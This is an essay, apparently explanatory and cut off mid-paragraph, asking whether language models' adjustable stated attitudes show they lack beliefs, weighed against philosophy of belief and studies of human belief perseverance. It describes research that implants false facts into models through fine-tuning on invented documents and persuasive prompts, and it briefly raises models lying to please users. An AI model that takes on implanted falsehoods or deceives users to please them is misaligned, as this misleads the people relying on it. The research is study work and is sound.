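# Do language models lack real beliefs because their stated attitudes can be changed? A comparison with human belief revision

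## Why would being adjustable show that a model has no real beliefs?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can change a model's answers about what is true, good or right by training it on new text or by rewording the question. Some conclude from this that the models don't really believe anything. Whether that follows depends on what belief requires, in people as well as in models.

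Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, gives the usual temperature for baking a cake, about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to make it answer 450°F instead. One was to put a persuasive text before the question, chosen as the most effective of twenty written by another model. The other was to train Llama further on some 40,000 machine-written documents, including textbooks and news articles, from an imagined world in which everyone bakes cakes at 450°F. They tried two dozen false claims like this. Except with the most absurd ones, either method usually got the model to use the false claim in related tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven. Other people can therefore change whether a model affirms or denies a claim.

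### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might put the highest probability on "be". To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

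Between input and output, the network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" comes to encode that "it" means the class. These numbers, called activations, last only as long as the calculation, which leaves the weights unchanged.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in text from websites, books and code, often trillions of words. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not much use in conversation, so the developers fine-tune it on example exchanges, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favor answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Anyone who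 has the weights can fine-tune the model further for their own purposes, as Slocum and colleagues did with the cakes.

A prompt is only input to the model. A chatbot's input usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow. All this text is called the context, and it can include more than users realize. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison published a conversation in which Claude described more text after the system prompt that its maker, Anthropic, makes public. The additional text covered memory, web search and file creation, among other things.

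A language model gives an answer *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *c*, *θ*), where *c* is the context and *θ* is the model's weights. Training changes *θ*, which affects every later conversation, whereas a prompt changes *c* and has an effect only while its text remains in the context.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared putting facts in the prompt with training them into the weights. They used invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. Before training, the model answered 4% of their questions correctly under lenient marking, and 91% when the prompt contained the fact. After training, it could answer without the fact in the prompt. But training a fact into the weights doesn't make it permanent. The researchers trained the model on twenty facts one after another, then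 tested it on the earlier ones. Under stricter marking, it answered 46% of those questions correctly if training had included varied examples of each fact, and 1% if training had just repeated the same sentence.

Companies use both prompts and training for ordinary purposes. Claude used to deny that Donald Trump was president because its training text ended too early and described Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic corrected this in the system prompt. In April 2026, Willison noticed that the correction was no longer in the prompt for version 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. Anthropic had set the same answer from outside, first through a prompt and then through training, and both changes improved it.

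### What a model says and what it believes

A reported attitude is what a person or a model says when asked whether something is true, good or right. To believe something is to take it to be true in a way that guides inference and action as well as speech. A model that answers "450°F" when asked for an oven temperature has a reported attitude. If it also sets a smart oven to 450°F and infers that bakeries must wear out their ovens quickly, there is at least more to explain than what it says. Theories differ on what else belief requires.

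A model may change what it says only because developers train models to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. If a model goes along with a false claim in its system prompt, it may simply be obeying. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. That doesn't show that the model believed the claim, just as an employee who says "according to the manual, it's 450" hasn't said whether they agree with the manual.

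A model's statements and behavior can also change by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their position on a question and gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests something about a person's view of veganism. Then they had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions of safety, and measured again. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, shifted its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behavior in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted its stated position in 24.9% of cases and its behavior in 40.0%, so measuring only its statements would have missed much of the change. Geng and colleagues add that people's statements and behavior may not match their underlying beliefs either, for example because people want to look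 good.

Attitudes also differ in whether they can be checked. Anyone with an oven can test the right temperature for a cake, but no measurement will settle whether a state should ban single-use plastics or whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Geng and colleagues asked models about 51 political issues before and after the models read long texts with a conservative or progressive leaning, and xAI's Grok 4 shifted in 27.2% of cases. It is hard to say whether that is a fault, because thoughtful people sometimes change their politics after reading a long book, and there is no agreed answer to judge the result against. A model that switches to 450°F for a cake has made a mistake, but one that switches sides on gun control may have been swayed by a good argument or by the sheer amount of text. A sceptic who draws a conclusion from one kind of case should expect to argue separately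 for applying it to the other.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against applying the word "believes" loosely to language models, since people ordinarily use it for creatures that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it, though it fits less badly once a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a seminar exchange in which an audience member objected to the word, and the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that those beliefs are consistent.

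The argument from adjustability is about belief, which is a separate matter from consciousness. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that we can understand belief, knowledge and desire in undemanding terms, as people do when they say what an animal wants or believes, but that conscious experience calls for much more caution. A model could have beliefs in this undemanding sense without having any experience.

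### The argument and its ambiguous premise

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. People can set a model's reported attitudes from outside, by training it on new text or by changing its prompt.
2. An attitude that people can set from outside is not a belief.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

The first premise is plausible for many attitudes, but the conclusion goes slightly further than the premises allow. If only the reported attitudes fail the test, a model might still have beliefs it doesn't report. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take this possibility seriously. A model that tells different users different things might have one steady aim, such as pleasing the current user, and its shifting answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

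The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which can't be right as stated. A teacher sets a pupil's belief about the boiling point of water, and a misprinted timetable sets a traveler's belief about the next train, but nobody concludes that the pupil and the traveler have no beliefs. Anyone who uses the premise must therefore mean something narrower by it, and there are at least four possible meanings.

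One reason might be that an attitude doesn't count as a belief if data put it there. On this view, the model says 350°F only because its training text did. Grzankowski and colleagues call such arguments etiological because they rely on causal history. In some versions, the history makes belief unnecessary as an explanation. This requires that the two explanations compete and that the one without beliefs is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. An account of someone's neurons doesn't ordinarily rule out that they went to the kitchen because they wanted a beer, so it isn't obvious why an account of matrix multiplication should rule out that a model has beliefs. In other versions, the history rules out belief altogether, and defending that claim takes a theory of belief. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer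 that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers pretrained it to predict them.

Oddly, this reading has little to do with adjustment, because the objection would apply equally to a model whose answers nobody could change. The relevant facts about training are already known, and no experiment in changing a model's answers would add to them.

A more common objection is that beliefs should offer some resistance to change, and a model's attitudes change too easily. Ease is a matter of degree, so testing this objection requires measuring how much text or argument it takes to change a model's attitudes and comparing the result with a standard, which presumably has to come from people. It also requires asking whether an attitude that is easy to instil can still work like a belief. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li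 and colleagues (2026) trained models on only a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, written as if by someone who thinks they are incapable. None of the training concerned factual questions. Yet when asked factual questions they were able to answer, these models said they didn't know roughly three to six times as often as models trained on reactions written from the opposite belief. If one sign of a belief is that it affects behaviour more widely, an attitude can show that sign even when it is easy to instil.

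A stronger version of the objection is that the attitudes change because of causes that are not reasons. Llama began to say 450°F although nothing about cakes or ovens had changed. The researchers had made the documents up, and training would have adjusted the weights in the same way if the documents had been true. That does seem unlike learning. But a person who read 40,000 documents that agreed about cakes, and none that disagreed, would probably change their mind too, and that would not be unreasonable. The causes are not always bad, either. When Anthropic used its prompt to tell Claude who was president, the information was correct.

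To test this version, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence, keep other things the same, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A single answer isn't enough, because two states that produce the same reported attitude now can respond differently to later evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows this with predictions that a model can reach in several ways, such as seeing a record of outcomes, reading a summary of them, or being told the rate. An ideal reasoner would form the same belief from 64 observations as from a summary of their counts, and would revise it equally in response to new evidence. How much the models revised their predictions depended on the form of the information and on the question asked. When they were simply told the rate, it counted for as much as 54 observations under one question, but no amount of evidence changed the prediction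 under another question that should have been equivalent.

Finally, the premise may mean that a model has no single attitude that could count as a belief. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes a plain version of this view, that the models "change their answers" and have no stable "opinion". Goldstein and Levinstein think instability across prompts is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If slightly rewording a question flips the model's answer, it is hard to say which answer the model was supposed to believe.

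The natural way to test whether a model has a stable attitude is to ask it the same question in many forms and see whether one attitude explains the answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did something close to this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicted them well enough that Smolin and Wilder call belief a useful description, and the predictions generally improved with capability. This is evidence against the claim that models never have stable attitudes, though they may still lack them on many particular questions.

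Occasional failures don't prove that a model lacks beliefs either. Grzankowski and colleagues recall that models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". This was probably because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters, which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Answers that change with the wording of a prompt might have a similar cause. The prompt may also have led the model to play a role. Or, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, in which case the changing answers would be like two people disagreeing.

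### The opposite complaint

Critics have also held nearly the reverse, that a language model cannot change its mind at all. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Talking to it changes the prompt but not the weights. If belief requires the ability to revise in response to evidence, as the philosopher Grace Helton holds, then a model with fixed weights seems a poor candidate for having beliefs, unless changes within a conversation count. But the weights stay fixed partly because people choose to run these systems that way. The same paper reports that a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited its own weights in a single conversation, without any training, and then did significantly better on problems it had never seen.

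The complaint that models are too easy to change conflicts with the complaint that their weights are fixed, so a sceptic can't simply add the two together and call the case twice as strong. If being easy to change counts against belief, then fixed weights should count somewhat in its favor. Likewise, a sceptic who objects to fixed weights should give a model some credit if a user can persuade it.

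The sceptic can hold both views by saying that conversation changes what a model says far too easily, while even good evidence in a conversation never changes what is stored in the model's weights. This position is coherent and probably better than the original argument. But the sceptic is now objecting to where the changes happen and what causes them, and no longer relies on the mere fact that people can adjust a model.

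## What do theories of belief say about how a belief must change?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the answer determines whether it matters where a change happens and what causes it. Most of their theories belong to one of three families.

### Three accounts of belief

On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief would say so if asked, refuse to wear a pair, feel revolted on seeing one and perhaps think less of a friend's taste for buying one. These dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, so the person might keep quiet in front of a friend who was proud of a new pair. For Schwitzgebel, having the belief just is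 having this pattern of dispositions, whatever goes on in the brain underneath and however the pattern came about. Being an extravert, likewise, just is being disposed to act, think and feel like one. If a pill could turn an extravert into an introvert tomorrow, that person would still be an extravert today. An easily altered state can therefore be a belief for as long as the pattern holds across a wide range of situations.

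Interpretationists hold that whether a system has beliefs depends on how an observer could interpret it. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behavior. Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that even a chess computer can pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe Donald Davidson's stricter version in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right about plain matters, such as whether it is raining, and that the speaker's beliefs largely fit together. On this view, an attitude that fit with none of the speaker's others would not be a belief. A Llama model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F passes Dennett's test fairly well, because an observer who attributes that belief to it can predict the code it writes for a smart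 oven. If its answer changed whenever someone reworded the question, attributing the belief would predict very little.

On representational accounts, a belief is a stored internal representation, structured somewhat like a sentence, that helps cause behavior. Jerry Fodor is the best-known defender of this view. A system might act just like a believer without containing any such representation, so on this view behavior alone can't show whether it has beliefs. The basic view doesn't require beliefs to be hard to change, since replacing one stored sentence with another might be very easy. But some versions make features of human psychology part of what belief is. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, that contrary evidence makes them uncomfortable, and that beliefs tend to grow stronger if left alone. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely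 to meet conditions like these, but doubts that they are the right test for intelligent systems in general. Vertebrate and insect eyes detect light by different mechanisms, and a biologist who wanted to understand vision in all animals wouldn't make one of those mechanisms part of the definition.

### Must a believer be able to change their mind?

These accounts mainly describe what a belief does while someone holds it. Grace Helton's theory, which lies behind the complaint that models with fixed weights can't have beliefs, concerns what the believer could do if the evidence turned against it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues in three steps:

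1. If someone believes something and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence that it is false, rationality obliges them to revise the belief.
2. If rationality obliges someone to revise a mental state, they can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So if someone believes something and has such evidence against it, they can revise the belief.

In Helton's sense, revising a belief means holding it less strongly, suspending judgment or giving it up. If someone can't do any of these when faced with strong evidence against it, the state they are in isn't a belief. It might be a supposition, a passing thought or a pretence.

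The claim about obligation rests on ordinary cases. Someone who believes there is fruit on the kitchen table and then sees an empty bowl should stop believing it. A parent who watches footage of their child shoplifting should stop believing that the child is innocent. Loyalty might give the parent a moral reason to go on believing. Helton thinks this reason would outweigh the rational obligation but not cancel it.

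The step from "ought" to "can" needs more defense. Someone who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for keeping a false belief that a Mandarin text in front of them would correct, while a fluent reader might be. One could object that the two readers have different evidence. Helton answers with the case of a person partway through a long mathematical proof, who has all the evidence for a difficult conclusion but has reached the limit of what they can process. This person isn't irrational for failing to draw the conclusion, and lack of evidence can't be the reason.

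Only missing mechanisms and skills excuse the believer in this way. Suppose someone is so fond of a friend that they can't accept that the friend stole from them. Affection is a mental state, not a mechanism. If they would accept the evidence once the affection had gone, Helton says they have the ability to revise their conviction, so it can be a belief.

Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the argument, adds that the revision has to be rational. Someone who believes there are no extraterrestrials might read in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one, and give up the belief because of the report. Or they might fall off their chair in shock, hit their head, and lose the belief because of the injury. The report sets off the change in both cases, but only the first is a response to evidence. A sceptic about language models would say that retraining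 is more like the head injury.

Helton requires only that believers be able to follow the evidence. Many philosophers require more, commonly that believers be strongly inclined to follow it, but people often aren't. Helton cites an experiment by Schwind and colleagues on neuro-enhancement, the use of medicines to improve healthy people's abilities. Participants saw short descriptions of eight arguments, four on each side, and chose one to read. They tended to choose an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly moved. When the researchers instead encouraged people to read an argument against their own view, those people moderated their view, so they had been able to revise it all along. Helton compares such people to a fragile glass wrapped in thick padding, which won't break when hit but is still fragile.

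Schwitzgebel, commenting on the earlier version, wondered whether this makes the condition too weak to be of much use. If a state counts as revisable when years of exposure to the evidence would eventually change it, few states may fail the test. Helton agreed that very slow revision still counts, and was willing to accept implicit biases as beliefs if people turned out to be able to revise them rationally.

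Delusions are a harder case for the theory. A person with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, and evidence to the contrary doesn't move them. Flores (2021), in *Delusional evidence responsiveness*, describes how some philosophers conclude from such cases that beliefs needn't respond to evidence, while others conclude that delusions aren't beliefs. On Helton's view, a delusion can be a belief only if the patient is able to revise it, however little they are inclined to. Flores argues that patients do have this ability, but that strange experiences, motives and biases stop them from using it. If so, a delusion can be a belief without being a counterexample to Helton's view.

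*Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* gives another reason for requiring the ability to respond to evidence. Flores argues that we single out beliefs from other mental states partly to know which states we can reason with each other about.

Helton's own test case is harder to explain away. Sheryl learns, from excellent evidence, that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers and hears from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, but she still turns up every Friday. On Helton's theory, Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, even though she says it is, acts on it and reasons from it.

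Helton replies that none of these signs guarantees belief. People who deceive themselves can sincerely assert what they don't believe. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence. A geometry student can suppose that a triangle has four sides and draw conclusions from that in order to refute it. Helton argues that even all the signs together aren't enough, using a novel in which a teenager says her uncle is a vampire, and acts and reasons as if he were, because he is in fact abusing her. Helton suggests that this is an elaborate pretence.

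The example from the novel gives little support to the verdict on Sheryl, though. The teenager knows the truth underneath, so we hesitate to say that she believes in the vampire, but Sheryl has no conflicting view of the market. The verdict on Sheryl therefore depends almost entirely on the argument from obligation, and Helton admits that the verdict is counterintuitive.

Neil Van Leeuwen, who also commented on the earlier version, doubted that anyone could establish a fact about psychology by arguing from an obligation. A couple may insist that their dog ought to come when called, but it doesn't follow that the dog can hear. Helton agreed that the facts come first. If people turned out to be able to revise hardly any of their mental states, she would give up the theory rather than conclude that people have hardly any beliefs.

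Michael Bishop pointed out a more awkward consequence, using the example of a gambler who bets on a proposition that follows from other things the gambler believes, but is too complex for the gambler to revise. The gambler's quicker sister, who could revise it, places the same bet. Helton has to say that only the sister believes the proposition. Helton agreed, and explained the matching bets by saying that both of them accept the proposition, whether or not they believe it. But then beliefs guide action only because they are a kind of acceptance, and the ability to revise them adds nothing to the explanation. Anyone who cares about beliefs because of what they lead people to do may consider this a serious drawback.

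### Does any theory require resistance?

Under Helton's condition, a state that can't change isn't a belief. This doesn't support the objection that a model's attitudes change too easily to be beliefs. Only a theory that requires beliefs to resist some changes could support that objection.

Schwitzgebel comes closest to saying how a belief must change. He thinks conscious experience is part of ordinary belief, so for systems that may have none he proposes a substitute, "belief*", that doesn't require it. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on it where it is relevant, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be "relatively stable, unless new evidence against the truth of" the claim comes up. A model can therefore drop a belief* at once if it gets good evidence against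 it, but a model that keeps changing its answer for no reason doesn't have the belief*.

By this standard, the models of March 2025 had some beliefs* and lacked others. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told Schwitzgebel that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes the opposite. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt, which is correct. Schwitzgebel doubted that either model had a belief* about the question it was asked, but thought that models probably did have one about Paris. Much more capable models have replaced these, but the method still makes sense because it assesses a model one topic at a time and doesn't require perfect consistency, which people lack too.

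Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that contrary evidence makes believers uncomfortable, but their account does not require beliefs to resist evidence. Some people avoid the discomfort by ignoring the evidence, while others change their minds to end it. Helton treats changing one's mind to end this discomfort as one of the main ways people revise their beliefs.

There is also a well-known argument that people can't change their beliefs simply by choosing to. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Deciding to Believe*, starts from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, so that to believe something is to take it to be true. If a person could acquire a belief at will, as they can raise a hand, they could acquire it whether it was true or not, and they would know this. But someone who knows that they have an attitude only because they chose to have it, and that they could have chosen it even if it were false,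 can't also regard it as something they take to be true. So nobody can, with full awareness, simply choose to believe something. For example, most people could earn a large sum by raising their right hand, but not by believing that today is a different day of the week.

Under Williams's conclusion, people can still decide what to believe by weighing the evidence and making up their minds. They can also acquire a belief indirectly, for instance by spending time only with people who hold it. The usual worry is that such schemes work only if the person deceives themselves about where the belief came from. That may be too strict, since a person could remember setting out to acquire the belief and think, rightly or wrongly, that they had found good evidence for it along the way.

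Williams's argument only limits what people can knowingly do to themselves. If a hypnotist makes someone believe that they once lived in Lisbon, the person can take this to be true because they don't know where the belief came from. The argument doesn't rule out beliefs that other people instill, so it doesn't show that an attitude someone else trained into a model can't be a belief. It does suggest a further test. If the person learns about the hypnotist, they have a reason to doubt that they ever lived in Lisbon, and a believer should be able to respond to that reason.

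### One sentence held in four ways

Van Leeuwen thinks the word "belief" covers at least two kinds of attitude, which he calls factual belief and religious credence. ("Credence" here doesn't mean a degree of confidence, as it does in probability theory.) A factual belief guides a person in every practical setting, at work as much as in church. It also governs imagination and inference, because people use their factual beliefs to fill in the background even when pretending or supposing something else. Finally, it is vulnerable to evidence, meaning that contrary evidence tends to extinguish it whether or not the person wants it to. Helton's condition is looser on this last point because it covers both voluntary and involuntary revision.

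In the exchange with Helton, Van Leeuwen illustrated the difference with two people who would both say, in September 1977, that Elvis Presley is alive. Presley had died the month before. Sam missed the news and plans to look up Presley's concert dates. Terry heard the news, rejected it and set up a shrine to worship him. We can add two people who know that Presley is dead. Ana supposes that he is alive, to work out what his next record might have sounded like, and Joe goes to a costume party and pretends that Presley is alive.

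| Attitude to "Elvis is alive" | If the person reads a report of the death | If the person wants to drop it | In other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's factual belief | It disappears, whether Sam likes it or not | Wanting to is not enough | It still guides what Sam does and says |
| Ana's supposition | Nothing has to change, because Ana knew already | Ana can drop it at any time | It applies only within that line of thought |
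| Joe's pretence | Nothing has to change, because Joe knew already | Joe can drop it at any time | It stops guiding Joe after the party |
| Terry's religious credence | It may survive or even grow stronger | Giving it up is much more of a choice than it is for Sam | It may matter at the shrine and much less elsewhere |

Of these four attitudes, Sam's belief is the easiest to change with a newspaper. Ana's supposition and Joe's pretence are the easiest to change by request. A friend can say "now suppose he's dead", and Ana will do so without having learned anything. So to judge whether an attitude is a belief, we need to know what changes it as well as how easily it changes. We would expect a single reliable report to change a factual belief, but if an instruction with no evidence behind it works just as well, the attitude looks more like supposition or pretence.

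The line between factual belief and religious credence is contested. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne (2016) and Neil Levy (2017) argued against Van Leeuwen that religious convictions are factual beliefs too. Levy objects that how much an attitude depends on its setting doesn't correlate with whether its content is religious. In the discussion of Helton's earlier version, John Schwenkler thought that people probably maintain their religious views as they do other firmly held views, by attending selectively to the evidence and finding holes in the objections. Another commentator there pointed out that people do lose their faith, for example after the death of a child. Van Leeuwen accepts that people sometimes give up a religious credence because of evidence, but says that doing so is much more of a choice than giving up a factual belief.

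If Levy is right, ordinary human beliefs also depend on their setting, so it would be unfair to require that a language model's beliefs don't. The contrast between Sam and Ana holds either way, and it is the more useful one for judging models.

### Standards for models, and belief by degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would count as a belief inside a language model. They point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work poorly on models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, for example, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a person. One tool they use is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect things such as whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards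 that whatever the probe finds should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To meet the standard of accuracy, the probe's readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that judged common facts correctly more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

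A check for coherence would have revealed this, because coherence requires a statement and its negation to get opposite readings, and two wordings of the same claim to get the same reading. But coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be accurate and coherent on many test sentences without representing what the model takes to be true.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this. The pattern of activity that separated true from false statements seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they ask for uniformity partly because researchers wouldn't otherwise know where to look for the next belief.

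The standard of use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by editing the model's internal activity so that it represents a true statement as false. If the model's answers then get systematically worse, it was probably using the representation. For example, a model that no longer represented umbrellas as keeping people dry might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

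None of the four standards covers how a belief should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this separately, and are reluctant to treat differences before and after training as a reason to deny that a model has beliefs. They think it may be reasonable to expect that new information within a single conversation wouldn't generally dislodge certain beliefs. But they leave the question open, partly because philosophers agree much less about how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together than about whether beliefs held at the same time should be consistent. Under their standards, rewording is therefore a bigger problem for a claim of belief than retraining is. A model's internal reading of a claim fails on coherence if it changes with the wording, but its reading of a claim that researchers have trained into it might still meet all four standards.

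A representation can meet each of these standards to different degrees. Helton similarly accepts that a state may be more or less of a belief, because the ability to revise it may come in degrees. How much a state counts as a belief is separate from how confident the person is. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain isn't very confident, but they are fully in that state of mind.

Shevlin suggests giving up the search for a sharp line, drawing on Andy Egan's proposal about delusions. People with Capgras delusion may be quite certain that an impostor has replaced their relative, yet they don't seem to work out who did it or why. Egan concludes that the delusion is partly like a belief and partly like something imagined, and that attitudes can resemble belief along many dimensions. Shevlin's possible examples are responsiveness to evidence, use in inference and emotional weight. Everyday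 beliefs differ widely on these. A political conviction may be part of someone's identity for decades, while a belief about where they left their glasses comes and goes. Much of what a language model picks up from a user lasts only as long as the conversation, so it is short-lived even compared with the belief about the glasses, but it might still strongly influence what the model infers.

One objection to such a liberal view is that it gives almost anything beliefs to some degree, including Dennett's chess computer. Shevlin replies that the computer's belief-like states concern only chess, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people can put into words, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. That seems a fair reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't tell us how stable or responsive to evidence an attitude has to be before we should call it a belief.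 To set that threshold sensibly, we would need to know how stable and responsive to evidence people's attitudes are.

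## How firmly do people hold what they say they believe?

Psychologists call the firmness of people's views attitude strength. In the 1990s, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined a strong attitude as one that persists over time, resists attack and influences what a person thinks and does. An attitude can have some of these features without the others. Someone may keep the same opinion of a distant war for thirty years without it making any difference to their life. Someone else may hear a rumor of a train strike, drive to work because of it and drop the idea by lunchtime.

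In studies, people keep some views after losing all their original reasons for them and abandon others within minutes, sometimes without noticing.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates did an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers gave them scores that had been fixed in advance. They later explained this to the participants, who understood and accepted the explanation. Even so, those who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had received low ones. Observers who watched the whole session, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions.

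Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) looked for it in beliefs about the world rather than about oneself. They gave students two short case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, each with the firefighter's answers to a questionnaire about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the bold one for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. Most of the students then learned that the researchers had invented the cases.

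In the second of these experiments, sixty students predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer new questions. Among students who never learned that the cases were invented, those who had read about a bold success expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had read about a cautious success expected them to choose it 39 points less often, making the gap between the two groups about 81 points. Learning the truth should have removed this gap, but only reduced it to 36 points. The gap was still 68 points among students who had written down why the relationship might hold before they learned the truth.

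Writing an explanation probably made the belief harder to dislodge because it gave people another reason to hold it. A student who has imagined a firefighter running into a burning building to save a family has a reason to think boldness helps, even without the two cases. Memory may also contribute. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer point out in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that it can be useful to store a conclusion without everything that led to it, especially if the premises are unlikely to come to mind together again. But the conclusion can then stay in memory after one of the premises turns out to be false.

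When Ross and colleagues told participants that the scores were false and also explained belief perseverance to them, most of their mistaken views of their own ability disappeared. The participants could therefore revise these views, as Grace Helton's theory requires of beliefs, but telling them only that the scores were false hadn't been enough. Debriefing doesn't always undo an experiment's effects, though. In dissertation research, Miketta found that participants whose self-image was threatened still showed unwanted effects a day or more later, despite being debriefed.

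### When it makes sense to hold on

People who keep a belief despite contrary evidence aren't always making a mistake. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025), in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, argue that resistance to changing one's mind is usually a reasonable compromise between accuracy, consistency among one's beliefs and saving mental effort. Beliefs form a network, so changing one may mean changing many others. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado draw on the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that evidence never contradicts a single hypothesis on its own, because a hypothesis only makes predictions in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong.

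A calculation shows how this protects some beliefs more than others. Suppose Maya is 95% sure that a friend is always punctual and 80% sure that her watch is right. The friend was due at noon, her watch reads noon, and the friend isn't there. This can't happen if both beliefs are true, and we'll assume it is equally likely in all the other cases. The probability that both were true was 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for the other cases. A punctual friend and a wrong watch account for 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of that, and an unpunctual friend and a correct watch account for 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. So Maya should now be 0.19/0.24, or about 79%, sure that the friend is punctual, but only 0.04/0.24, or about 17%, sure that the watch is right.

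The same observation lowers one belief by 16 points and the other by 63. Maya had less reason to trust the watch to begin with, so she isn't being stubborn about her friend. We would judge someone differently if they kept blaming watches after years of late arrivals. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado cite models in which people adjust peripheral beliefs first and change the structure of their belief network only later, much as Otto Neurath's sailors must repair their ship plank by plank at sea.

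This defense doesn't cover the students who read about firefighters. They had read two case studies only a few minutes earlier, so they hadn't had years to build other beliefs on the link between boldness and success. Anderson and colleagues accept that invented cases might remind someone of good evidence they already had, which would make it reasonable to keep the new belief. But the researchers led similar students to opposite conclusions with equal ease, and boldness can't both help and hinder firefighters overall. At least some of the students must have kept their belief without good reason.

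### Answers that vary from one interview to the next

Political surveys give a very different impression. Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions about every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse found that, on a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered at random, about ten in twenty would have done so. This result could happen if six people had fixed opinions and the other fourteen guessed, because about seven of the fourteen would pick the same side twice by chance.

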